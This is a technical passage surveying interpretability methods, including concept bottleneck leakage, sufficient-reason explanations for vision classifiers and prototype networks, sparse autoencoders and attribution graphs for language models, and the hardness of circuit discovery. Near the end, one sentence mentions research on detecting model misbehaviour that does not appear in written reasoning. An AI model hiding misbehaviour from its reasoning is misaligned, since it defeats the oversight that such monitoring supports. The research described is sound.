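Researchers usually measure leakage with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the example of two equally common species with black wings, the true concept carries no information about the species, while the values 0.91 and 0.97 carry one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The leakage is the difference, which is one bit.

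*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of concept model by this measure. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a model that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing because they don't determine the decision, so a low leakage score is useful only if the head relies on the concepts. These figures come from one training run per model.

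The measurements are uncertain because researchers must estimate mutual information by training another classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the choice of this classifier affects how stable the results are (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage.

Another approach is to change the training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each concept's internal representation from the concept's true value alone. If the predictions are accurate, the representation contains little besides the concept. In the black-wings example, the two species would then get nearly the same value.

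### Sufficient reasons for ordinary image classifiers

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, computed concept-based explanations for classifiers that have no concept layer. They chose 150 to 300 common words as concepts and looked for a direction in the classifier's activations that corresponded to each one.

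The direction for "wheel" is the average of CLIP's activations for dozens of captions containing the word, such as "a photo of a wheel" and "a sketch of a wheel". Two fitted linear maps translate the classifier's activations to CLIP's and back. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's activations and the concept's direction, so it can be negative.

Erasing a concept changes the activations so that its strength becomes zero, ideally without affecting the other concepts. This takes care when directions overlap. Suppose an image has activations (2, 1), "wheel" has the direction (1, 0) and "road" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product of each direction with the activations gives both concepts a strength of 2. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the activations to (0, 1), which erases "wheel" but also lowers "road" to 0.8. The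 activations (0, 2.5) erase "wheel" and keep "road" at 2.

Canizales and colleagues generalize this with a method that makes the smallest change giving every concept its required score. If z is the vector of activations, the columns of the matrix C are the concept directions, and s lists the scores to remove, with zeros for concepts that should stay, the new activations are

z − C(CᵀC)⁺s,

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some directions are redundant. After the erasure, the method translates the result back and lets the classifier's head decide.

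A set of concepts is sufficient if the decision stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. If ten of 300 concepts are kept, there are 2²⁹⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, ways to erase some of the rest. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original decision. They can then erase all the other concepts at once, because if the decision stays the same, restoring any of them cannot change it. Each check takes one forward pass through the head.

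Exhaustive search is still infeasible under this assumption, because 300 concepts have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But only about 4.5 million of these subsets contain one to three concepts, and 45,150 contain one or two. Canizales and colleagues searched all the sets of one or two. They also used a search with counterexamples, like the one for short reviews. Here, a counterexample is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the decision. They stopped this search after 250 proposed sets per image.

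### Results and evidence for the assumption

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP itself and two kinds of older classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. They grouped images by the classifier's behaviour, such as "correctly recognized cars" or "rivers mistaken for crop fields", and used at most 700 images per group.

A few explanations often covered a whole group of images. In each of the four groups discussed in detail, at least one erasure method needed no more than five explanations to cover every image. For ResNet-18, the single concept "taxi" was sufficient for 86% of the recognized cars, and for CLIP, "reptile" was sufficient for 94% of the frogs. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones.

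With the two faster erasure methods, the version of the search with counterexamples took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, or less than a second per image. Trying all sets of up to two concepts took about 8 to 10 seconds per image. Sets of up to three would take roughly a hundred times as long, or about a quarter of an hour per image. Many runs exceeded the ten-hour limit with a third erasure method, LEACE, which computes a new transformation for each set of erased concepts.

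All these sufficiency checks depend on the assumption about restoring concepts. To test it, Canizales and colleagues took explanations that had passed the quick check, restored up to ten random concepts one at a time, and recorded how often the decision stayed the same.

| Classifier and images | n | Decision stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, deer | 150 | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, cars | 300 | 72.2% |
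| ResNet-18, crop fields | 300 | 70.9% |
| ResNet-18, rivers mistaken for crop fields | 300 | 52.5% |
| VGG19, cats | 200 | 75.3% |
| VGG19, crop fields | 200 | 98.9% |

One changed decision is enough to show that a set isn't a sufficient reason, so many of the reported explanations don't meet the definition. Canizales and colleagues argue that the assumption still holds in a probabilistic sense, and point out that the test focuses on difficult cases. If half of the erased concepts were restored, the activations would be closer to the original and the decision would probably change less often.

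They also had to exclude images whose predictions changed even when the full set of concepts was kept. This can happen because one erasure method first rebuilds the activations from a few concepts, which can change the prediction before anything is erased. For VGG19, this exclusion often left no images, so they didn't use that method there. The coverage figures therefore apply only to images that the vocabulary can describe well enough to reproduce the original prediction.

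Even if a set passed every possible check, the guarantee would be narrow, because each free concept is only ever kept at its original strength in this image or set to zero. If "taxi" is sufficient for a photograph of a car, erasing other concepts from that photograph does not change the decision. Adding a strong "wings" signal may change it, and another photograph with the same "taxi" strength may get a different label. Masking words in a review has the same limitation.

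### Networks that compare images with prototypes

A prototype network bases its decisions on stored pieces of training images, called prototypes, instead of named concepts. One prototype might be the beak of a particular penguin. The network divides an image into a grid and compares the activations at each position with each prototype. A prototype's score is its best match anywhere in the image, and a linear head adds up the weighted scores.

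ProtoPNet, the standard network of this kind, explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with a made-up example that this can be misleading:

| Prototype | Score in the image | Score in another image | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
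|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first image gets 115 points for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. An explanation with only the top prototype includes just the royal beak, which the network found with a score of 8. The second image fits this explanation equally well, but gets 137 points for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin.

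Adding the next-highest prototype fixes the problem. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and no other prototype scores above 3, the emperor penguin can lead by at most 30 + 30 + 6 = 66 points from the first three prototypes. The royal beak alone contributes 80 points to the other species, so the decision is certain. Although the neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, it belongs in the explanation because its low score limits the scores of the remaining prototypes.

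Soria and colleagues also compute more detailed explanations, in which a feature is a pair of one position and one prototype, and its value is the distance between them. Each explanation lists enough pairs to guarantee that every image with the same distances for those pairs gets the same label. The proof applies to all activations that satisfy certain bounds, including any that no image produces, so it holds for all images without a verifier for the encoder.

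The bounds come from the triangle inequality. If the activations at some position are 2 units from one prototype, and that prototype is 10 units from a second, the activations must be between 8 and 12 units from the second. Fixing one distance therefore restricts many others.

The table shows the average length of explanations for correctly classified images. The bird network has about 2,000 prototypes and 49 positions, which gives n = 98,000.

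| Dataset | Prototypes, when adding the highest-scoring first | Pairs of position and prototype |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 6.6 |
| Cars | 12.3 | 992 |
| Birds | 217 | 671 |

ProtoPNet usually explains a decision with ten prototypes, which is enough on average only for the digits. Explanations for misclassified birds were even longer and needed all 98,000 pairs. The explanations may be long partly because the bounds are loose, and a tighter calculation could leave out more pairs.

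The calculation needs no solver, and its number of steps grows with the square of the explanation's length. Soria and colleagues do not report times per image, but a variant that computes the bounds differently exceeded a two-day limit on some of the higher-resolution image datasets.

### Impossible combinations of concepts

Unlike the distances in a prototype network, named concepts don't restrict each other automatically, so someone has to state the restrictions. Otherwise, a sufficient reason also has to cover descriptions that make no sense, such as a bird with red wings but no wings.

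Suppose a classifier outputs yes if a bird has wings and has red wings. If all combinations of concepts are allowed, the minimum sufficient reason for a yes contains both concepts, because the classifier outputs no if either is missing. If we exclude the impossible case of a bird with red wings but no wings, "has red wings" is sufficient by itself. For a linear head with 112 concepts, the worst case may be a bird whose wings are entirely black, entirely white and entirely red at once.

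Soria and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues that restricts the free features to possible values. The restriction adds no difficulty when the table of decisions is small, as with the loan applications, but it can make a sufficiency check much harder with larger vocabularies.

To see why, suppose a linear classifier answers yes if at least p concepts are present, and we have a list of pairs of concepts that can't occur together. The classifier answers no for an image with none of the concepts. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that answer exactly when no p concepts can all occur together. Equivalently, the graph connecting every two concepts that can occur together has no clique of size p. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard, whereas without the list it only requires adding up the weights.

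Some restrictions are much easier to handle. If exactly one of ten wing colours must apply, we can replace the ten yes-or-no concepts with one feature with ten values, just as housing is a single categorical feature in the German Credit data.

The bird data allow an even stronger restriction, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concepts. Their labels therefore contain at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible descriptions, and a sufficiency check against this list takes one pass through at most 200 rows. But the encoder gets 3.4% of the concepts wrong, or nearly four of the 112 in an average photograph, so many of its descriptions aren't on the list. An explanation checked only against the list may therefore fail for the actual classifier.

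If every species has a different description, an encoder forced to output one of the 200 descriptions would have determined the species before the head ran. The 112 concepts together would then be another version of the lender's "verdict" field.

### Whether the concepts keep their meaning

Named concepts meet some of the previous section's four conditions for a small vocabulary better than others. In a strict bottleneck, the concepts always determine the decision, because the head receives nothing else. An ordinary classifier can also use information outside the vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues tested this on CLIP by erasing all the concepts at once. With 50 concepts, two of the three erasure methods changed the prediction for fewer than half of the images, while with 150, all three changed it for at least three quarters. Where the prediction did not change, an explanation in concepts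 would leave out what determined it.

This guarantee can make a strict bottleneck less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, Espinosa Zarlenga notes that an animal classifier without the concept "scales" would have trouble recognizing reptiles. Leakage can make up for the missing concept, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary for an accurate model.

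Critics object that users can't reconstruct the model's reasoning if concepts carry hidden information, and that correcting a concept may have unpredictable effects. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that corrections still work if training also rewards correct decisions when all concepts have their true values. This is a good defence of leaky models for making and correcting predictions, but it doesn't help with sufficient reasons, because holding a leaky concept constant also holds constant information that its name doesn't describe. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that claims about interpretability can't be tested without a definition. Sufficient reasons provide a definition under which leakage harms interpretability.

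Whether a person can tell a concept's value from the image depends on the vocabulary. Radiologists routinely grade bone spurs, and birdwatchers can see the colour of a wing. But for VGG19's satellite images of crop fields, the concepts that were most often sufficient on their own were "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost", and a person can't check whether a field looks modest. The assumption about restoring concepts held almost perfectly for this group, so passing that test is little evidence that an explanation makes sense.

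The odd words may partly come from the translation between VGG19 and CLIP. In one check, a separate detector for "wings" gave 0.33 after a round trip through CLIP's activations and still gave 0.19 after "wings" was erased. With CLIP and ResNet-18, erasing "wings" made the value clearly negative.

The hardest condition to meet is that the guarantee cover images as well as activations. To test this, Canizales and colleagues chose, for each of several classes, concepts whose erasure from the activations changes the decision, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship. They then used an image generator to remove those concepts from photographs. The classifiers still gave 96% of the edited images their original label. "Sea" remained present in the activations, apparently because the encoder inferred it from the ship. An explanation that mentions the sea may therefore be correct about the head but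 misleading about what would happen if the sea were missing from the image.

Soria and colleagues' guarantee covers images, but only those with exactly the same distances to the listed prototypes as the image being explained, and few other photographs are likely to have them. Prototypes also have no names, so people have to guess what a matching piece of an image has in common with the prototype.

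For a single image, a person can partly make up for the missing guarantee by checking the concepts. If the model has labeled a blemish on an X-ray as a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and rerun the head. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the models became considerably more accurate than ordinary networks. A radiologist can check all ten concepts for an X-ray, but checking all 112 for a bird photograph would probably take longer than identifying the bird.

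## Language models described by features learned from their activations

Nobody can list in advance every concept that a language model might use to answer a question, the way a radiologist can list ten things to check on a knee X-ray. Researchers instead train a second, simpler network to find recurring patterns in the model's activations, and name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it occurs. There can be millions of these learned features.

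### Training a sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers, often several thousand. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists rather than to a single number, and that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. This works only if few concepts apply to any one token, because the overlapping directions of many concepts would interfere with each other.

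A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into one strength per feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions on activations from a large collection of texts to make the following quantity small:

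‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that drives most of the strengths to zero. Some versions have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary, the list of feature directions, contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activations from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

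Dictionaries grew quickly. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. A year later, Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a dictionary of 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About two thirds of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Also in 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

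To test how much of the model's behaviour the features capture, which the share of variance doesn't show, one can replace the activations with the rebuilt ones and let the model continue from there. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This estimate is for an autoencoder at a single layer, and using several at once could worsen performance further. These comparisons with compute are rough because the right curve relating compute to performance is hard to find.

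So the features alone don't determine the model's decisions. Researchers can restore what is missing by adding an error term, x − x̂, to the rebuilt activations. The features and the error term together determine every decision, but the error term consists of thousands of unnamed numbers. If an explanation has to include it, the reader doesn't learn what it contributed.

### The dictionary and the active features

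If every feature in the dictionary counts as an input feature, n is 34 million for a single token. Each feature has a separate strength on each token, so a 20-token text has n = 680 million, compared with n = 20 when the tokens themselves are the features.

Counting only the active features makes n much smaller, but 100 active features still have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, which would take 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check at a million a second. Searching only for short explanations is feasible for a single token. There are 166,750 sets of one to three features, and if checking a set means deleting all the other active features and running the model once, the search takes 28 minutes at 100 runs a second. With 100 active features on each of 20 tokens, the same search would take about five months.

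Checking sufficiency by deleting features assumes that inactive features stay inactive. Suppose a customer-service model offers a refund when the feature "complaint" is active and "joke" is not. For a serious complaint, "complaint" is sufficient as long as we only delete features, because deleting can't make "joke" active. But the model won't offer a refund for a message that is both a complaint and a joke, so a sufficient reason that covers other messages has to include the absence of "joke".

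A sufficient reason may have to list a very large number of absent features. Suppose a score is 8 points above the decision threshold, and each of a million inactive features would lower it by 0.01 if it became active. At most 800 of them can be left free, so a sufficient reason has to state that the other 999,200 are absent. The explanation becomes much shorter if we only consider texts with at most 300 active features. Newly active features can then lower the score by at most 3 points, so the reason doesn't have to mention any absences.

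This limit on active features doesn't make sufficiency checks easy in general, because features can interact. For example, a model can have one feature for each vertex of a graph and change its decision when at least s(s − 1)/2 edges join its active features. If at most s features can be active, this happens exactly when the active features form a clique of size s. For an instance with no active features, the empty set is then a sufficient reason exactly when the graph has no such clique. So checking sufficiency is probably not FPT even when the parameter is the limit on active features.

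### Attribution graphs

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to reduce the active features to a number people can study. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's neurons from the layer's input. Transcoder features therefore describe steps in the computation. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

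To make a graph for one prompt, a program first records which features are active. It then freezes the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, along with a few other quantities, and adds error terms for everything the transcoders miss. With these changes, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. Because of the frozen quantities, the direct effect of one feature on the input of another is the first feature's strength times a constant. The program calculates all these effects and removes the features that contribute little to the output.

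In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" leads to "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features lead to features that make the model output "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the output to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step rather than a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

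Pruning typically reduced the number of features and other nodes about tenfold, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explained by about 20%. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related ones by hand. Without the error terms and the frozen attention pattern, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. The Anthropic team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

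An attribution graph is not a sufficient reason, because its frozen quantities and error terms come from one prompt and would differ for another. It also doesn't explain why the model attended to certain tokens. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to explain this for GPT-2 by training separate transcoders on the quantities that determine attention. These transcoders have about 10 to 20 active features per token.

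Searching for the shortest explanation among all the features in a graph would be a mistake, because a minimum sufficient reason could leave out the path through "Texas", which is the useful part of the graph. The features that make the model output "Austin" come just before the output, so holding them fixed may be enough to fix the answer. The explanation would then be only that the model was about to output "Austin", much like an explanation that cites the lender's verdict field.

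Weights between features can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even with a perfect dictionary, features have to interact through a limited number of activations. Two features that never occur together in real text can therefore have a large weight between them by accident. A guarantee over all combinations of features would have to account for such weights, although they may never affect an actual answer.

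### Averaging over a whole message

A conversation contains far more active features than a single token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Kevin Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over all tokens in a message and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features are active for each input to the autoencoder, a 500-token message has 50,000 feature activations when each token is encoded separately and 100 when only the average is encoded.

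In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest features for individual tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. But the averaged features were enough to pick out the right message from ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the token features.

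Averaged features help people find interesting parts of a transcript, but they can't replace token features in a sufficient reason. Many different sequences of activations have the same average, and these sequences may lead to different replies. Holding the averaged features fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's decision stays the same.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed that different autoencoders often don't find the same features. This makes features less convincing as a vocabulary. A small dictionary had one feature for text in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one mainly for digits and one mainly for letters. Researchers call this feature splitting.

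David Chanin and colleagues described a more serious problem, absorption, in 2024. A feature may seem to represent "starts with S" but stay inactive on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over that information. The penalty in training encourages this. In the earlier example, (1, 0) could stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about "short". The word has activations (3, 4), and the combined direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild them with a smaller penalty than the other two, so training switches off "starts with S" for this word.

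Absorption makes explanations misleading. If a sufficient reason includes an inactive "starts with S" feature, a reader will conclude that the word starts with another letter, but it may be "short" or any other S word with its own feature. This resembles the leakage in concept bottleneck models.

Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes in 2025. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and found that some of them supplied information the smaller one had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many features were combinations of others. For example, "Einstein" could be split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries therefore don't simply get closer to a set of basic units. Leask and colleagues suggested looking for such units in other ways or choosing a dictionary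 size to suit the task.

The length of an explanation depends partly on the dictionary of features. For the same language model, an answer about Einstein might have a sufficient reason with one feature in a large dictionary and three in a small one. A dictionary with a feature for every common question would allow very short explanations, but each would only repeat the question.

Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2025 by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained models. But even a random network preserves information about its input token, so an autoencoder can find a real feature for the word "file" in it. Bricken and colleagues had also tested a random network and found many features for single tokens. Heap's result is therefore stronger evidence against the scores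 than against all learned features. A high score doesn't show that a feature represents something the model learned, or that the model uses it.

### Names written after training

A concept bottleneck model is trained to detect concepts that were named in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns features without names, so each feature's description is a guess based on texts in which the feature was active. To test a description, researchers often ask a language model to predict from it alone where the feature will be active, then compare the predictions with the real activations.

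Test results can make a feature's description look more accurate than it is, because most features are rarely active. About 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary were active at least once in the sample, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token. An average feature was therefore active on at most about one token in 40,000. Suppose a description lets a reader correctly classify 99% of the tokens on which such a feature is active and 99% of those on which it is inactive. If the feature is active on 100 of four million tokens, the reader would find 99 of them but also pick about 40,000 inactive ones, so only about 0.25% of the reader's picks would be correct. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples would give the description a score of 99%.

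A sufficient reason may also depend on a feature's exact strength. If the decision is certain only when "complaint" has a strength of at least 4.2, knowing that a message contains a complaint isn't enough. People can run the autoencoder to get the strength, but then they can't use the text to check whether the feature is right.

### Neurons instead of learned features

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that the model's own neurons may be a better vocabulary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of an older image model, InceptionV1, had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. In newer architectures of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

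Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that the models' neurons were sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In tests reported in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons were also active in only one kind of context.

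Using neurons instead of learned features avoids reconstruction error and having to choose a dictionary size, but n remains large. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If 8% mattered on each token, that would leave about 37,000, over a hundred times the number of active features in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. Its effect is easy to name, but a reader would struggle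 to predict the neuron's value from a text.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person may still be able to understand them, but an explanation that lists them all could be long.

The large laboratories have moved away from trying to describe whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. This work can use learned features without finding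 a minimum sufficient reason, because a feature that reveals a problem is useful even if it doesn't determine the model's decision.

### Finding the smallest circuit

A circuit is a set of a network's internal units that reproduces some behaviour when the other units are switched off. It resembles a sufficient reason, with internal units in place of input features. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find small circuits in multilayer perceptrons.

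The parameters for the problem of finding a circuit in a network include the network's number of layers, layer width, numbers of input units, output units and total units, and largest weight and bias, as well as the same quantities for the circuit. Finding a small circuit for one given input is NP-complete. It is W[1]-hard even if the parameter combines the network's numbers of layers, input units and output units, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit.

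The proof reduces from the problem of finding a clique of p vertices in a graph, and it needs a network with only one input, which is set to 1. The network has one unit for each vertex of the graph and one for each edge. A vertex unit copies the input. An edge unit adds the units for its two endpoints and subtracts 1, so it is on only if both endpoint units are present. The output unit is on if at least p(p − 1)/2 edge units are on. We then ask for a circuit with at most p(p − 1)/2 + p + 2 units.

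For p = 3, the limit is 8 units. The circuit needs the input, the output and three line units, so it can have at most three point units. If the graph contains a triangle, its three points and three lines are enough. If the graph is a square, any three of its lines touch all four points, so the circuit needs 9 units. In general, a circuit within the limit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size p.

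With n = 1 and q = 2, the network's decision table has two rows, and finding a minimum sufficient reason is trivial. But finding the smallest circuit is still W[1]-hard, because the search is over units rather than inputs. The problem is FPT if the parameter is the total number of units, since a program can try every set of them.

The number of inputs is also part of the parameter in the hardness results for finding units whose removal changes the output and for finding units that every sufficient circuit shares. It is not part of the parameter in the results on clamping, which sets units to a fixed value, or patching, which gives them values from another input. As expected, it is also absent from the result on sufficient reasons, because exhaustive search over binary inputs is FPT in the number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason of size k is W[1]-hard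 in k even for networks with one hidden layer.

A small number of input features does help with one of their problems, which is to decide whether a network's behaviour survives the removal of any few units from a given set. For a single input, this problem is FPT in the size of the set. For all possible inputs, their table lists it as FPT when the number of input features is also a parameter, and as open otherwise.

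Adolfi and colleagues also propose an easier goal, which is to find a circuit with at least one unit that it can't do without. A program lists the units in any order and removes them from the start of the list. Since removing none preserves the behaviour and removing all of them destroys it, there must be a point where removing one more unit destroys it, and the circuit left at that point needs that unit. The program finds such a point by repeatedly halving the interval between a number of removals that works and one that doesn't, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 units. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary units.

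### Circuits with guarantees

Most methods for finding circuits test them only on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's on a whole region of inputs. They place the network and the circuit side by side, give both the same input, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs.

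Each circuit must work for three images and for every change of at most ε to their pixels. For the image classifiers, the circuit's score for the correct class must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's score. TaxiNet, which helps keep an aircraft on the taxiway, outputs a number, so the tolerance applies to that number. The units are neurons for MNIST and filters for the other networks, where each filter detects a pattern across the whole image. The table compares the results with those from a version of the method that tests only the three images.

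| Network | Units | ε | Units kept, with proof | Time, with proof | Units kept, samples only | Sample-based circuits that hold for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 0.01 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 12.6 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 16.5 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 28.9 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 9.5% |

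The paper reports 31 neurons for the MNIST network, but the layers it lists add up to 34. The sample-based method took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the sample-based ones.

The guarantee doesn't necessarily preserve the label, because a change in score within the tolerance can be enough to give another class the highest score. Hadad and colleagues also tested a condition on MNIST that keeps the correct class's score above the next-highest score. Under this condition, the proved circuits had 12.0 neurons on average, compared with 5.2 for the sample-based ones. Of the sample-based circuits, 73% met the condition throughout the region.

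These circuits come from a single pass over the units, so they may not be subset-minimal. Suppose a network computes u + v − w, and v always equals w. The unit u is enough by itself, and so are all three together, but u and v without w are not. A pass that starts with all three may keep both v and w because it can't remove either one alone, although removing both together would work. This can't happen with sufficient reasons, because adding a feature never breaks the guarantee.

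The problem disappears if the removed units can take any combination of values that they have on inputs in the region, instead of being set to zero. A unit that we add back then has its actual value, which the check already covered, so larger circuits remain valid and the single pass gives a subset-minimal one. In a separate experiment by Hadad and colleagues that tested only the original images, letting the removed units vary hardly changed the size of the circuits. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept 65.6 of 72 filters on average, compared with 65.1 when the removed units were set to zero. The MNIST circuits kept 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0. But the proofs took 90 minutes for each CIFAR-10 circuit.

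Finding the smallest circuit by checking every subset of units is feasible only for the smallest network. TaxiNet's eight filters have 256 subsets, and checking them all would take about an hour and a half at the average speed of the single pass. The 31 neurons of the MNIST network have about two billion subsets, which would take about 1,300 years. Hadad and colleagues therefore look for small sets of units whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every valid circuit must contain at least one unit from each such set, which gives a lower bound on its size. In some MNIST runs, the circuit from the single pass matched this bound, so it was the smallest possible.

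Unlike a test on activations alone, these proofs cover actual inputs to the network, but the regions are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region for the traffic signs contains no image files other than the original three. For MNIST, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Language models would add another difficulty, because tokens can't change by a small amount. One could let their embeddings vary slightly, as La Malfa and colleagues did for short reviews, but a region that small may contain no other text.
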